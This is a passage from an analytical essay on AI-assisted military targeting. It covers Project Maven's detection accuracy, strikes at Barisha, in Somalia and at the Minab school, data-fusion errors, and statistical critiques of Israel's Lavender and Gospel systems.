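Few test results for Maven are public, and most of those are old. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. In a comparison from early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Yet in a May 2024 speech quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that its models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance".

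Both could be true if they refer to different models, objects or landscapes. The 60 percent figure also doesn't measure false alarms, and a commander might still use a detector with that accuracy. Suppose 100 launchers appear in a month of footage, and analysts have time to watch a tenth of it. At 84 percent accuracy, they would find about eight launchers, while a detector that processes all the footage at 60 percent would find 60. The Modern War Institute (2026) likewise writes that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

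No newer recognition rate for Maven appears to be public, and image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the old numbers are a poor guide to the current system. The NGA has a scheme to assess image models for accuracy, reliability and security, and by 2025 it had accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation should help military users choose between models, but outsiders can't check Whitworth's claim without the scores and test conditions.

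A detector learns whatever visual patterns separated the objects in its training images, so it can fail when conditions change those patterns. In desert footage, a tank may be a dark shape with a sharp shadow and tracks behind it. Snow covers the outline and changes the contrast, and trees hide half the vehicle. Decoys are built to imitate the pattern of a real target, and an enemy who learns what the detector responds to can build more of them. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among Maven's known difficulties, and reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

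Retraining can repair some of this. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 the algorithms were poorly adapted to Ukraine, snow and tanks. The US team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv, and pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight. The team had thousands of new examples in that column and people watching for failures, neither of which a special operations team has on a single night raid.

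### The van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the founder of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat says he and two friends were driving home through the village from work at an olive press. US aircraft fired on their van. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military has maintained that the men were enemy combatants.

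Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In Shabibi's retelling, most of the surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The rest of the timeline comes from a confidential 2020 Pentagon report, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had fought moments before. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without US forces trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, and the strike followed almost at once. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour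 the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. When the men fled the van, US forces fired at them again.

By the end of that sequence the military had reached five conclusions, which had very different support:

| Conclusion | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| There is a vehicle. | Maven's detector | Correct |
| It is heading towards US troops. | Troops watching the road | Correct |
| The driver ignored a warning. | Troops and aircrew | The driver had seconds to respond. |
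| The van carries weapons. | A pilot, after the first hit | The pilot saw what looked like secondary explosions. The report could not establish what they were. |
| The men are enemy combatants. | The Pentagon's review | NPR found no evidence beyond the judgment troops made that night. |

Only the first conclusion came from the image model, and it was right. As with the farmer's truck, "vehicle" became a proxy for "threat", but at Barisha people made that substitution. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that the case looked to him like misidentification, in which troops mistake a civilian vehicle for a hostile one.

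Better recognition would therefore not have saved the men. Even if a detector found every vehicle on a road and never mistook anything else for one, 999 in 1,000 of the boxes it drew would mark people who pose no threat if only one van in a thousand were dangerous. On a quiet night those boxes do no harm. During a raid they draw the attention of armed people, who have only moments to decide whether the thing in the box is hostile. Had the van gone undetected, it might have driven past without anyone having to decide what to do about it.

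The van might also have been a car bomb, and a commander with troops on the road has good reason to want early warning of any vehicle. The troops might have fired on it without Maven's help, because they could see it on the road for at least part of that last minute. NPR's account of the Pentagon file does not mention AI. It is also not public what label and score the detector gave the van, how long before the strike it gave them, or whether anyone looked at the van more closely as a result. The extra notice could have been used to give an earlier and clearer warning, which is probably the best use of a detection that nobody yet understands.

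The survivor's lawyers have given the Pentagon receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the days before the raid. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in 2024 that it was close to finishing a second review. Central Command never released the results, so any lesson about the detector has not been shared outside the military.

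### The claim that Maven makes strikes more precise

Supporters of military AI argue that algorithms will make decisions more precise and so reduce civilian and friendly-fire deaths. Kraus reports that two members of the Maven team made this case. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed Maven's deployment on drone feeds. The other, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Palantir told Airwars and the news site The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

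The argument is plausible for mistakes in seeing. A detector that spots a child walking into a courtyard can stop a strike, and the person in the bushes in Somalia shows that these models sometimes detect what people miss. But the Barisha strike began with that kind of success. The Kabul strike is also a doubtful example, because the military's mistake there seems to have been about what it saw. NPR reports that the military claimed a secondary explosion in that case too, and later admitted this was wrong.

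Most of the published evidence for Maven concerns speed. Whitworth said that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 (Breaking Defense, 2025). An NGA official told Manson that computer vision increased the number of US targets from under a hundred a day to a thousand. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were the right ones. If the share of mistaken strikes halves while the number of strikes rises tenfold, there are five times as many mistaken strikes. Supporters can fairly reply that a war sometimes requires the additional strikes, but that is an argument about military effectiveness, and precision needs separate evidence.

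### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a study by Airwars and The Intercept published in November, looked for such evidence in Somalia. Airwars keeps records of alleged US strikes there going back to 2007. The study took December 2017, when Maven reached the Baledogle airbase, and compared the two years on either side of it. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the last row here follows:

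| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because strikes became more frequent. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the rate is also less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31, numbers small enough that the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance.

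The rules for strikes also changed in the same period, which is the larger difficulty. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits on strikes (The Intercept, 2019). Those limits had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes, the harm per strike, or both. Amnesty International blamed loosened rules of engagement for fatal misidentifications in Somalia, though US Africa Command rejected all of its findings (The Intercept, 2019).

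The dates also make the comparison harder. The "before" period runs from December 2015 to December 2017, so it combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new ones. Harm could therefore rise between the two periods even if Maven had no effect. Strikes were already increasing before the software arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number, and Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The operators also disconnected the software, so Maven was in Somalia but not in use for part of the "after" period.

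A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same areas. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible", according to the study itself. The number of victims is also disputed. Africa Command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, yet the United States acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for all of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

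Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion and put the burden of proof on those who promise greater precision, but they don't show that Maven made things worse. Maven might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, or it might have added to them, and the totals would look much the same.

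### A strike in Iraq that may have used Maven

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that Maven had helped find the targets. She stressed that people had checked its suggestions and that it did not make the decision to strike, as Nadibaidze and colleagues recount.

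One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. A military report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, and another in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. An Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to the family, but it did not explain how the strike came about. The family says it received no compensation.

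When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both answers can be true only if "no indication" means that no one recorded the software's role, which would make the first answer weak evidence that AI was not used.

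Even if investigators proved that Maven had flagged the car, they would not know what led to al-Rawi's death. The planners may have identified the car correctly but misjudged who was nearby. To determine whether the error was in the identification or in the estimate of who was nearby, an investigator would need the original detection, its score and anything analysts later added to it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they cover whether a strike hurt civilians but not the technology that helped select the target.

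## Data fusion and the strike on the Minab school

An image detector can locate a building but can't show who uses it or what for. To find out, staff compare the detection with other records, such as older photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Data fusion means matching records from many sources to one place, object or person and merging them into a single picture. The Maven Smart System fused data for US forces in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the result a "common operating picture" in a talk, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

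On the first day of that war, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. The US military's target records apparently still listed the building as part of a naval base.

### How a merged record loses its history

Fusion starts with matching, or deciding whether two records concern the same thing. A program may compare coordinates for buildings, and names and phone numbers for people. It scores how similar two records are and links those above a threshold. If the threshold is low, it may link the records of an arms depot and the bakery next door, and if it is high, it may keep two files on the same building, each lacking information the other contains. The program then merges the linked records into one entry, often with a single value for each field, such as location, function or date.

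Suppose three records concern the packing shed on the farmer's land. In 2014 an informant, whom his handler only half believed, reported that the army kept ammunition there. In 2019 an analyst copied this into a regional summary and left out the handler's doubt. Last week a satellite photographed the shed with trucks outside. The program correctly links all three records to the shed and produces the entry "ammunition depot, three sources, updated last week". But the claim about ammunition is twelve years old, two of the three sources come from the same informant, and the photograph that supplied the recent date shows only a shed and some trucks.

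Counting one informant more than once can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the odds that the shed is a depot are even at first, and an informant is four times as likely to report a depot if there is one than if there isn't. A single report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Three independent reports would raise them to 64 to 1, or more than 98 percent. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the correct figure is still 80 percent, but a program can't detect the repetition unless each report records its original source.

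Losing the date also makes outdated entries hard to tell from current ones. If 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, almost 10% will have done so after a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). A list of 1,000 ten-year-old entries would then contain about 96 wrong ones, even if every entry was right when written.

Software can prevent much of this by storing a source, date and confidence level with every field, but someone still has to read and act on that information.

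### From naval base to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, formed one compound. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and reports a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that a sports field covered the asphalt and that the walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's colourful website. A satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

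The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the database of potential targets. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. Either the DIA or US Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation.

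According to Just Security, the DIA's coding still classed the school as part of the base. But one of the Washington Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The Substack writer dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that one number covered the whole compound. That is a guess, but it would explain how the school could have been given the same status as the base next door.

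In 2019 an analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and that they used images seven years old. If that figure is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the play area were already there, so they should have shown that the building was no longer part of the base.

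The Pentagon's target-development platform also repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, sources told Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts could not update everything in time.

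Minab only partly fits the pattern of the packing shed. The system had tracked the age of its data and reported it to people, but the analyst's note, which would have shown them what had changed, was missing.

Two more checks might have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional process in US doctrine that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone began it. The other is an assessment by specialists in civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts that these specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated information, according to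 Cohen and colleagues.

### The missiles and the death toll

The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons attended the school and died in the strike, gave the Washington Post a later time. He said he reached the door at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

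Just Security describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils after the first. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two missiles. The number and timing matter because a gap between missiles might have given someone a chance to notice the mistake and stop the attack.

Video from that day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base. Unlike Iran and Israel, the United States has Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the military's preliminary inquiry found that US forces had hit the school.

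| Deaths | Who gave the count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes |
| At least 165 | Not attributed | Just Security |
| At least 168 | Information cited in a UN communication in July, not a final count | EconoTimes |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media | Washington Post |
| At least 182: 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media | Cohen and colleagues |

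The number 168 appears once as a count of children killed and once as a count of everyone killed, so one of the two may be a copying error. The UN mission's figure is the lowest, but it comes from a formal inquiry outside both governments. Human Rights Watch (2026) checked lists of the reported dead and matched some names to identifying details on body bags and caskets.

### An investigation without a published report

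A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

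Cohen's sources describe a less careful process, saying that Central Command "locked down" the interviews with those involved, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The US official said the outside investigation was meant to replace that review.

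Members of Congress asked for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no release date.

Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Just Security argues that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of the intent this crime requires, and that a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic. It makes an exception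 for commanders who had received a specific warning that the classification was wrong. The alerts that CNN's sources describe were about old data and did not specifically identify the building as a school, but they make it harder to argue that the commanders had no reason to check.

### What part AI played

Sources in the first reports mostly blamed people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site was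 not already on a target list.

But the Washington Post also reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In October Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, linked Maven to the strike on the school itself. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Bloomberg report, military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

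These accounts can all be true. People wrote the entry and failed to correct it, and software may then have picked it up and presented it as a recommendation. Just Security had earlier written that AI may have "laundered" the old error into the strike plan "with a false aura of analytical confidence". Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" therefore now looks too strong. But Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed sources, and if the site was already on an approved list, commanders might well have struck it without a recommendation from Maven.

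Several facts would help to settle the matter, and none of them is public:

- whether the site came from an old list or was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the last weeks before the war
- whether the people who approved the strike saw Maven's recommendation, and whether the age of the entry appeared beside it
- whether Claude, the language model in the US version of Maven, had anything to do with this site
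- who approved the school as a target

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but AI could still have played a role, since a person making the final decision can rely too much on its output.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven worked as built and recommended a site that the records classed as military. It would then have used that classification as a proxy for whether the site was military at the time of the strike, and the strike would involve both an alignment failure and overtrust. If the site instead came from an old list and nobody consulted Maven about it, AI had little to do with these deaths. The public evidence does not show which account is correct.

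### How correct steps lead to the wrong place

Whatever Maven's role was, the strike illustrates a danger particular to data fusion. Once a stale entry is accepted as fact, everyone who relies on it can do their job properly and still contribute to striking the wrong target. A lawyer who is asked whether a naval base is a lawful target will correctly answer yes. An officer who estimates civilian deaths at an unoccupied military building will arrive at a low number. A planner can calculate the coordinates correctly, and the missile can hit exactly that point.

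When the models in a chain err independently, improving any one of them improves the whole chain. But if the entry is wrong and nobody questions it, the strike will hit the school even if every later step is done perfectly, and a more accurate missile only makes the school's destruction more certain.

The Minab site was a fixed target that planners chose in advance, so it should have gone through the slower targeting process, which has many reviewers. But extra reviewers add little if they all read the same database entry. Catching the error required a second source, such as a recent photograph, the school's website or the 2019 note. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* that old imagery is common and that the first intelligence on a target is "just the start". Targeting staff are then supposed to corroborate that intelligence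 and look at the site again in as close to real time as they can.

Outdated records caused mistaken strikes long before Maven. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade reportedly resulted from an outdated map, and in the mid-2010s some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An analyst who opens an old file may notice the date and stop, but software can draw on thousands of old files in minutes and present them all in the same format. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Washington Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model" was the biggest challenge. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

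### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because computer vision can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and a simple internet search might have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also hope to see target lists automatically checked against services such as Google Maps.

Part of this technology already existed. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool Palantir demonstrated in 2025 that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the No Strike List, the US military's worldwide register of protected sites. Users choose the search radius, any other data to include and how often to run the check. A Palantir engineer said that other AI tools could scan news reports, photographs and social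 media posts for signs of civilians, which users then confirm or reject. It is not public whether anyone ran such a check on the Minab site.

There is a good case for these tools, because there was plenty of evidence and a building doesn't move, so there is time to examine it. But whether a check would have worked at Minab depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

Software that detects changes between two images could have found the school's fence only if the earlier image was as old as the military label, so the database had to retain the label's date. The fence was already there in 2019, so a comparison of a 2019 image with one from 2026 would have missed it, though it might have picked up the walls built around a neighbouring clinic in 2022.

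The check also had to cover the right area. If one entry covered the whole compound, a model checking for a naval base at Minab would have correctly found one.

An internet search has the same matching problem. English-language reports spell the school's name in at least five ways, from Shajarah Tayyiba to Shajaret Tayebe, and the program would have had to connect the right website or map listing to one building on a block that also held military buildings. A search limited to the No Strike List would have found nothing if the school was missing from it, and the magazine notes that this list can also be out of date. A result of "no concerns found" might then have made the staff more confident in the wrong entry.

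Such a check should also run on every site by default. Albergotti reports that reviewers commonly send a target for closer image comparison when they notice something odd. That helps when someone already doubts a target, but nobody seems to have doubted the one in Minab.

False alarms would be manageable in a planned campaign. Suppose ten sites on a list of 1,000 have become civilian, and the check finds nine of them but also wrongly flags one in twenty of the other 990. Staff would have about 59 alerts to investigate, which would take 15 analysts one day at two hours per alert. That would add little to the "thousands of hours" that the Israeli military says the two countries spent identifying sites.

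David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who likes these tools, doubts that they would apply in a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day. At 20,000 a day, the same error rates would require almost 300 analysts. Deptula also expects such targets to be far from civilians. The base at Minab shared a block with a school, which is a reason for caution about that expectation.

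The hardest requirement is a rule for what happens after an alert. Commanders at Minab reportedly had warnings that their data was old and went ahead anyway. Another warning might not have stopped them either, although "there seems to be a school here" is harder to dismiss than "this entry is old". A stronger rule would take a flagged site off the list until a named person had checked a recent image and signed off on the site. Removing the site permanently would be a mistake, because an enemy could then protect a missile depot by registering it online as a school. In the example above, holding back all 59 flagged sites would have delayed about 6 percent of the strikes, and a fixed target such as a naval base could still have been struck the next day.

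## Target nomination and Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems

The Minab school was already in a target database, but in Gaza the Israeli military used AI to find new targets. It had run low on known ones during the bombing that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, and AI produced hundreds more, according to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. Two Israeli systems became known for nominating targets for the strike list: Gospel, which proposed buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which scored people.

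Most of what outsiders know about Lavender and Gospel comes from unnamed Israeli soldiers and officers, and the military disputes much of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

### What each system reportedly did

The Washington Post describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. They search a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data that soldiers call "the pool", and return the coordinates of possible tunnels, rockets and other sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds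 those that pass to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

That fabric is fairly direct evidence of a rocket, but Gospel also listed other kinds of targets. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, names the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Even if a program identified the right tower block every time, that accuracy would not make the block a lawful target.

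Lavender became public through *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of marked people and alerted operators when those people came home, where the military then bombed them. Three people familiar with the systems described similar scoring to The Washington Post.

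The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The IDF may use the name "Lavender" only for the database, while another program produces the scores.

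### How a program learns from known members

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, which is designed for data where only some examples of one kind are labelled. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both kinds, such as pictures with trucks and pictures without them. An army looking for unknown militants has only a list of people it believes are militants and a population about whom it mostly knows nothing.

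Developers mark the people on the list as positives and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled people are mostly civilians, with some undiscovered militants. The program has a set of features for each person. A book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gives examples of features for this kind of "target machine": sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. The program finds combinations of features that are more common among the listed people than among the rest, and scores everyone on how well they fit.

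What the program can learn directly is the chance that a person with certain features is *on the list*. Developers want the chance that the person is a *member*, and can get it by dividing:

P(member, given the features) = P(listed, given the features) ÷ P(listed, given membership)

Suppose intelligence staff have listed 6,000 of 30,000 militants, or one in five. If one in ten people with a certain phone pattern is on the list, half the people with that pattern are militants (0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5).

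The division works only if the listed members are a fair sample of all members, and in Gaza they probably weren't. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were junior. A program trained on closely tracked commanders and then used to find junior operatives faces distribution shift from the start.

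The war also changed the features. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. After that, a new address was weak evidence about anyone. One of Abraham's sources made the same point about phones, which people constantly lose, swap and lend during a war. It is not publicly known whether the developers adjusted the scores for these changes.

The method can rank people well when the list is representative, so Human Rights Watch's conclusion that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too harsh as a verdict on the technique itself. But the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so the developers can't use them to measure how many civilians the program flags. To measure that, someone has to investigate a sample of flagged people by other means.

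### Resemblance and the legal test

According to the IDF's own summary of the law, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes people to be civilians. The sources describe Lavender's score as a measure of resemblance to known members, which is a proxy for membership, as it was for the farmer whose habits matched those of rocket crews. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the example of someone who merely went to the same school as a fighter.

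Abraham's sources named several kinds of people whom Lavender flagged wrongly, and the causes differ:

| Reported cause of the wrong flag | Where the error lies | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives had communication patterns like those of members. | Resemblance stood in for membership. | Evidence of what the person does |
| The training list included civil defence workers. | The label was broader than "military wing". | A stricter training list |
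| A resident had the same name and nickname as an operative. | Software matched records of two different people. | Better matching of records |
| A resident was using a phone that an operative once owned. | The phone stood in for the person. | Confirmation of who holds the phone |

The choice of training data is the clearest of the four alignment failures. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on such data will flag more people like them. Even officers who wanted a long target list did not want these people on it. B. said that when the definition was broad, the machine brought up civil defence staff and police "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs".

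Phones changing hands may have caused more deaths than any fault in the scoring. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, B. said that if a marked man had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, the military would bomb that person at home with his family. He attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to this. In such cases, the score could be entirely correct for the man who used to carry the phone.

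### Two meanings of "90 percent"

News reports often repeated that Lavender was 90 percent accurate. The phrase can describe two very different systems.

Imagine a population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of them militants, and a test that is right 90 percent of the time about militants and also about everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
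| Others | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test correctly classifies 900,000 out of a million people, but only 27,000 of the 124,000 people it flags, or about 22 percent, are militants. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it is also why most of the brigade's launcher alerts were false.

The accuracy figure reported for Lavender has a different denominator because it covers only people the system had flagged. According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of them about two weeks into the war and found that the system was right about 90 percent of them. If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were errors. To do as well in the imagined population, the test would have to wrongly flag about one non-militant in 320 instead of one in ten.

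The base-rate calculation therefore doesn't prove that Lavender was right only 22 percent of the time. But the sample is also weaker evidence than it appears. Because it included 300 people, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 87 to 93 percent for Lavender's accuracy, or about 2,400 to 5,000 errors in 37,000. By Abraham's account, the checkers tested for "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas ran a government as well as an army. If they considered a policeman affiliated, he counted as a correct identification. Checking affiliation also wouldn't show who was carrying the phone on the night of a strike.

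The length of the list also casts doubt on the 90 percent figure. Ninety percent of 37,000 names is 33,300. If Gaza had only 30,000 militants, the list could be at most 81 percent accurate, even if it included all of them. A source quoted in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later podcast interview with Abraham, put the suspected number at 40,000. Even then, Lavender would have had to find five in six of them, though Israel had not been tracking most of them before the war. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the 90 percent came from a shorter list with a stricter cut-off.

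Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 people it attacked, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of people killed by mistake.

### The cut-off as a policy choice

People choose the cut-off for such scores, as they do for an image detector. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the Unit 8200 officer said in his lecture. According to B., superiors shouted at the officers for more targets, and on a day without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

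Lowering the cut-off does more damage than the average accuracy of the list reveals. Here is an invented case, again with 30,000 militants in the population:

| Length of list | Militants on it | Share of the whole list that is right | Share of the newly added names that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 16,500 | 83% | 70% |
| 37,000 | 23,400 | 63% | 41% |

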